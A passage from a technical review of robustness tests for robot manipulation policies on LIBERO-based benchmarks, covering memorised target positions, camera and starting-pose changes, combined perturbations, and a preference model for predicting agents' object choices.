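where x(s) is the object's position in test situation s and c is a single stored position. If R is 1 cm, one stored position lies within 1 cm of every test position. The Object suite's task files specify a 5-by-5 cm square for the target. The test situations supplied with the benchmark don't use it, and in six of the ten tasks the target is always at the same point.

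Allada and colleagues then ran a hand-written pick-and-place program that looked up the average target position for the task and received no image or instruction. On one task it succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, but in only 10 of 30 when they placed the target anywhere in the specified square. It succeeded in all 30 when given the true positions, so the new positions weren't harder to reach.

They also displaced the program's grasp target by fixed amounts, with ten runs per distance.

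| Displacement | 0 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task from the previous test | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Another task | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

These counts can roughly test whether distance predicts failure. If the success rate changes linearly between the tested distances, the first row implies an average of 38 per cent over a 5-by-5 cm square, compared with the observed 33 per cent. The agreement may be partly luck, because the program succeeded in only 6 of 10 runs without displacement here, but in 25 of 30 before. Allada and colleagues don't show that any trained policy stores such a constant.

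In LIBERO-PRO, success fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units for OpenVLA and π0, and 0.4 for π0.5. If these units are metres, as they normally are in LIBERO's simulator, the limits are at least five times the 4 cm displacement at which reaching for the stored position failed. Any success at displacements between 4 and 20 cm would then mean that the policies adjust their reach at least partly by sight.

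### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO with a wider set of changes. The layout changes add unfamiliar objects or move the target, and the camera changes affect only the fixed camera, not the wrist camera. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
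|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Moving the camera doesn't change which movement is correct, so a policy that worked out where objects are in space would succeed just as often. The large drops in success suggest that these policies depend on where objects appear in the image. The wrist camera reduces the drop somewhat for OpenVLA-OFT. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs. When both images were black, success fell to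 nearly zero.

When the arm starts from a new pose, it needs a different movement to reach the object. A policy that replays a recorded series of displacements will move the arm to the wrong place.

Layout changes include both adding extra objects and moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, the performance of five policies fell little with extra objects but much more with a moved target. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies have memorised positions, which agrees with the tests that moved or swapped objects. The combined layout score hides this difference, because a policy can do well with extra objects and badly with moved targets and still score over 70 per cent.

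### More varied data and newer policies

Fei and colleagues also built a training set of over 20,000 successful runs with more varied scenes, and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on it. Its success on the full benchmark of 10,030 changed tasks rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. One possible reason is that the policy can reuse familiar movements when the camera changes, but needs new ones when the starting pose changes. The added data may also have varied the camera more than the pose.

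This result could be due to better coverage or a better representation. More varied training data bring the test scenes closer to some demonstration, which would help even a policy that only recalls its demonstrations. An engineer could distinguish the two explanations by training on one range of camera angles and testing on another.

Newer policies do better, including on the changes that older ones failed on. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0, built on a language model with about 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 80.0 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus tasks without any training on changed scenes. That is slightly more than OpenVLA-OFT achieved with the 20,000 extra runs. The losses still differed by suite.

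| Suite | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.4% | 86.3% |
| Object | 100% | 83.4% |
| Goal | 97.6% | 75.4% |
| Long | 92.0% | 75.5% |

The world-action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8 per cent of runs on the altered tasks and 98.2 per cent on the original ones. When the starting pose was changed, it succeeded in 96.2 per cent of runs, whereas none of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested had exceeded 50.3 per cent. A policy that replayed displacements from a fixed pose could not achieve this. *ΔWAM* attributes the gain to a training method that gives more weight to errors in directions that respond to the robot's actions, but says that the method does not solve the problem of changed viewpoints or large rearrangements of the scene.

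The changes a policy can handle depend on the pretrained network it starts from as well as on the training method. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a method called JAM with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, using two pretrained networks, Ovis-U1 and Wan. When the camera changed, JAM with Ovis-U1 completed 71 tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline completed. With Wan, these counts were almost even, at 31 and 28. Wan gained most from JAM when the robot's starting state changed, with counts of 45 and 10, but Ovis-U1 did not improve under that change.

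A policy with a high LIBERO-Plus score may still fail to find objects that have been moved. In *ΔWAM*'s comparison, π0.5 scored 85.7 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, but it succeeded in only 38 per cent of runs with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO's Goal suite. The two versions of π0.5 may have been trained differently. The benchmarks also differ, since most LIBERO-Plus changes leave the target where it was.

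### Combining things that the policy knows

Even if we know how a policy copes with each change, we still have to predict what happens when two occur together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, using a covariance among successful runs. Write s₀₀ for success with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for success with one change, s₁₁ for success with both, and S for the sum of all four. Their measure then simplifies to

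Δ = (s₁₁·s₀₀ − s₁₀·s₀₁) / S².

The interaction between two changes is zero if each reduces the success rate by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 per cent of runs without changes, 59.7 per cent with a changed camera and 76.7 per cent with image noise. If the two changes acted independently, it would succeed in about 47 per cent of runs with both (59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1).

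The measured gaps were consistently negative, so multiplying separate results gives too optimistic a forecast. Fei and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy's representations are entangled, but it could also have a simpler cause. If a grasp tolerates 2 cm of error and each change shifts the hand by 1.5 cm, either change alone is harmless. Together they can shift it by 3 cm and make every grasp fail, even if the policy represents the two changes entirely separately.

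Combining skills is harder to score, because a failure can have several causes. Zhou and colleagues tested a policy that could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction combined the two. They conclude that it replays memorised movements. But π0 could often join the halves of two tasks when Li switched its instruction halfway. A policy that fails on a combined instruction may therefore have reusable parts but be unable to tell when to move from one to the next.

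In *HiMaCon*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a related test for policies that learn to predict concept codes along with their actions. The researchers learn the codes from 90 LIBERO tasks, then apply them to ten longer tasks, each made of two of the 90 in sequence, and to ten tasks in an unfamiliar environment. They report that the codes improve performance. However, LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of every task, and a policy that trains on demonstrations of the longer tasks has already seen the two parts combined. A stricter test would train the policy only on demonstrations of the separate parts.

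### Predicting choices from training history

Many of the explanations so far came after the results. Zhou and colleagues, and Fei and colleagues, measured a drop in success and then inferred that the policies had memorised positions. Allada and colleagues computed the placement radius without running a policy, but didn't forecast how many runs would fail. The 38 per cent figure for their program also uses results that were already known. Kang and colleagues came closer to a forecast because they stated a general hypothesis based on earlier observations, then tested whether it held across eight datasets.

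In a study of agents in mazes, researchers made their predictions before the test. They trained each agent to find one kind of object, such as black plus signs, and then another, such as red circles. Afterwards they put two different objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent went to. The objects' 24 possible combinations of colour and shape give 276 such pairs, and the agents had never had to choose between objects during training.

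Their choices followed a pattern. Agents trained on red diamonds often went to other red objects, and agents trained on blue crosses often went to other crosses. To describe the pattern, the researchers gave each kind of object i a value vᵢ and modelled the probability of choosing i over j as

P(i over j) = exp(vᵢ) / [exp(vᵢ) + exp(vⱼ)].

If a red diamond has a value of 2, a red circle 1 and a blue cross 0, the agent chooses the diamond over the circle in 73 per cent of trials and over the cross in 88 per cent. The 24 values fit the 276 choice probabilities well. A good fit wasn't guaranteed, because the formula can't represent an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

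Fitting the values describes choices the agent has already made. A second method, latent policy gradient, makes the forecast by predicting how each stage of training will change the values. The researchers used it to predict the choices of agents whose training sequences they had held out. The method needs only the new agent's training history, not measurements of its behaviour or activations.

The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the object, so the results don't show whether the method works for imitation. A cloned policy is trained to match recorded movements, and when two familiar objects are in view it may head for a point between them, which the formula doesn't allow for. It may also choose by place rather than by object. A test with a robot arm could use six objects in four places, which again gives 24 combinations. Two objects can't occupy the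 same place, so 216 of the 276 pairs of combinations would be possible. If the fitted values varied with the place but hardly with the object, the policy would be choosing by place, and an engineer could predict which way the arm would go after someone rearranged the objects.
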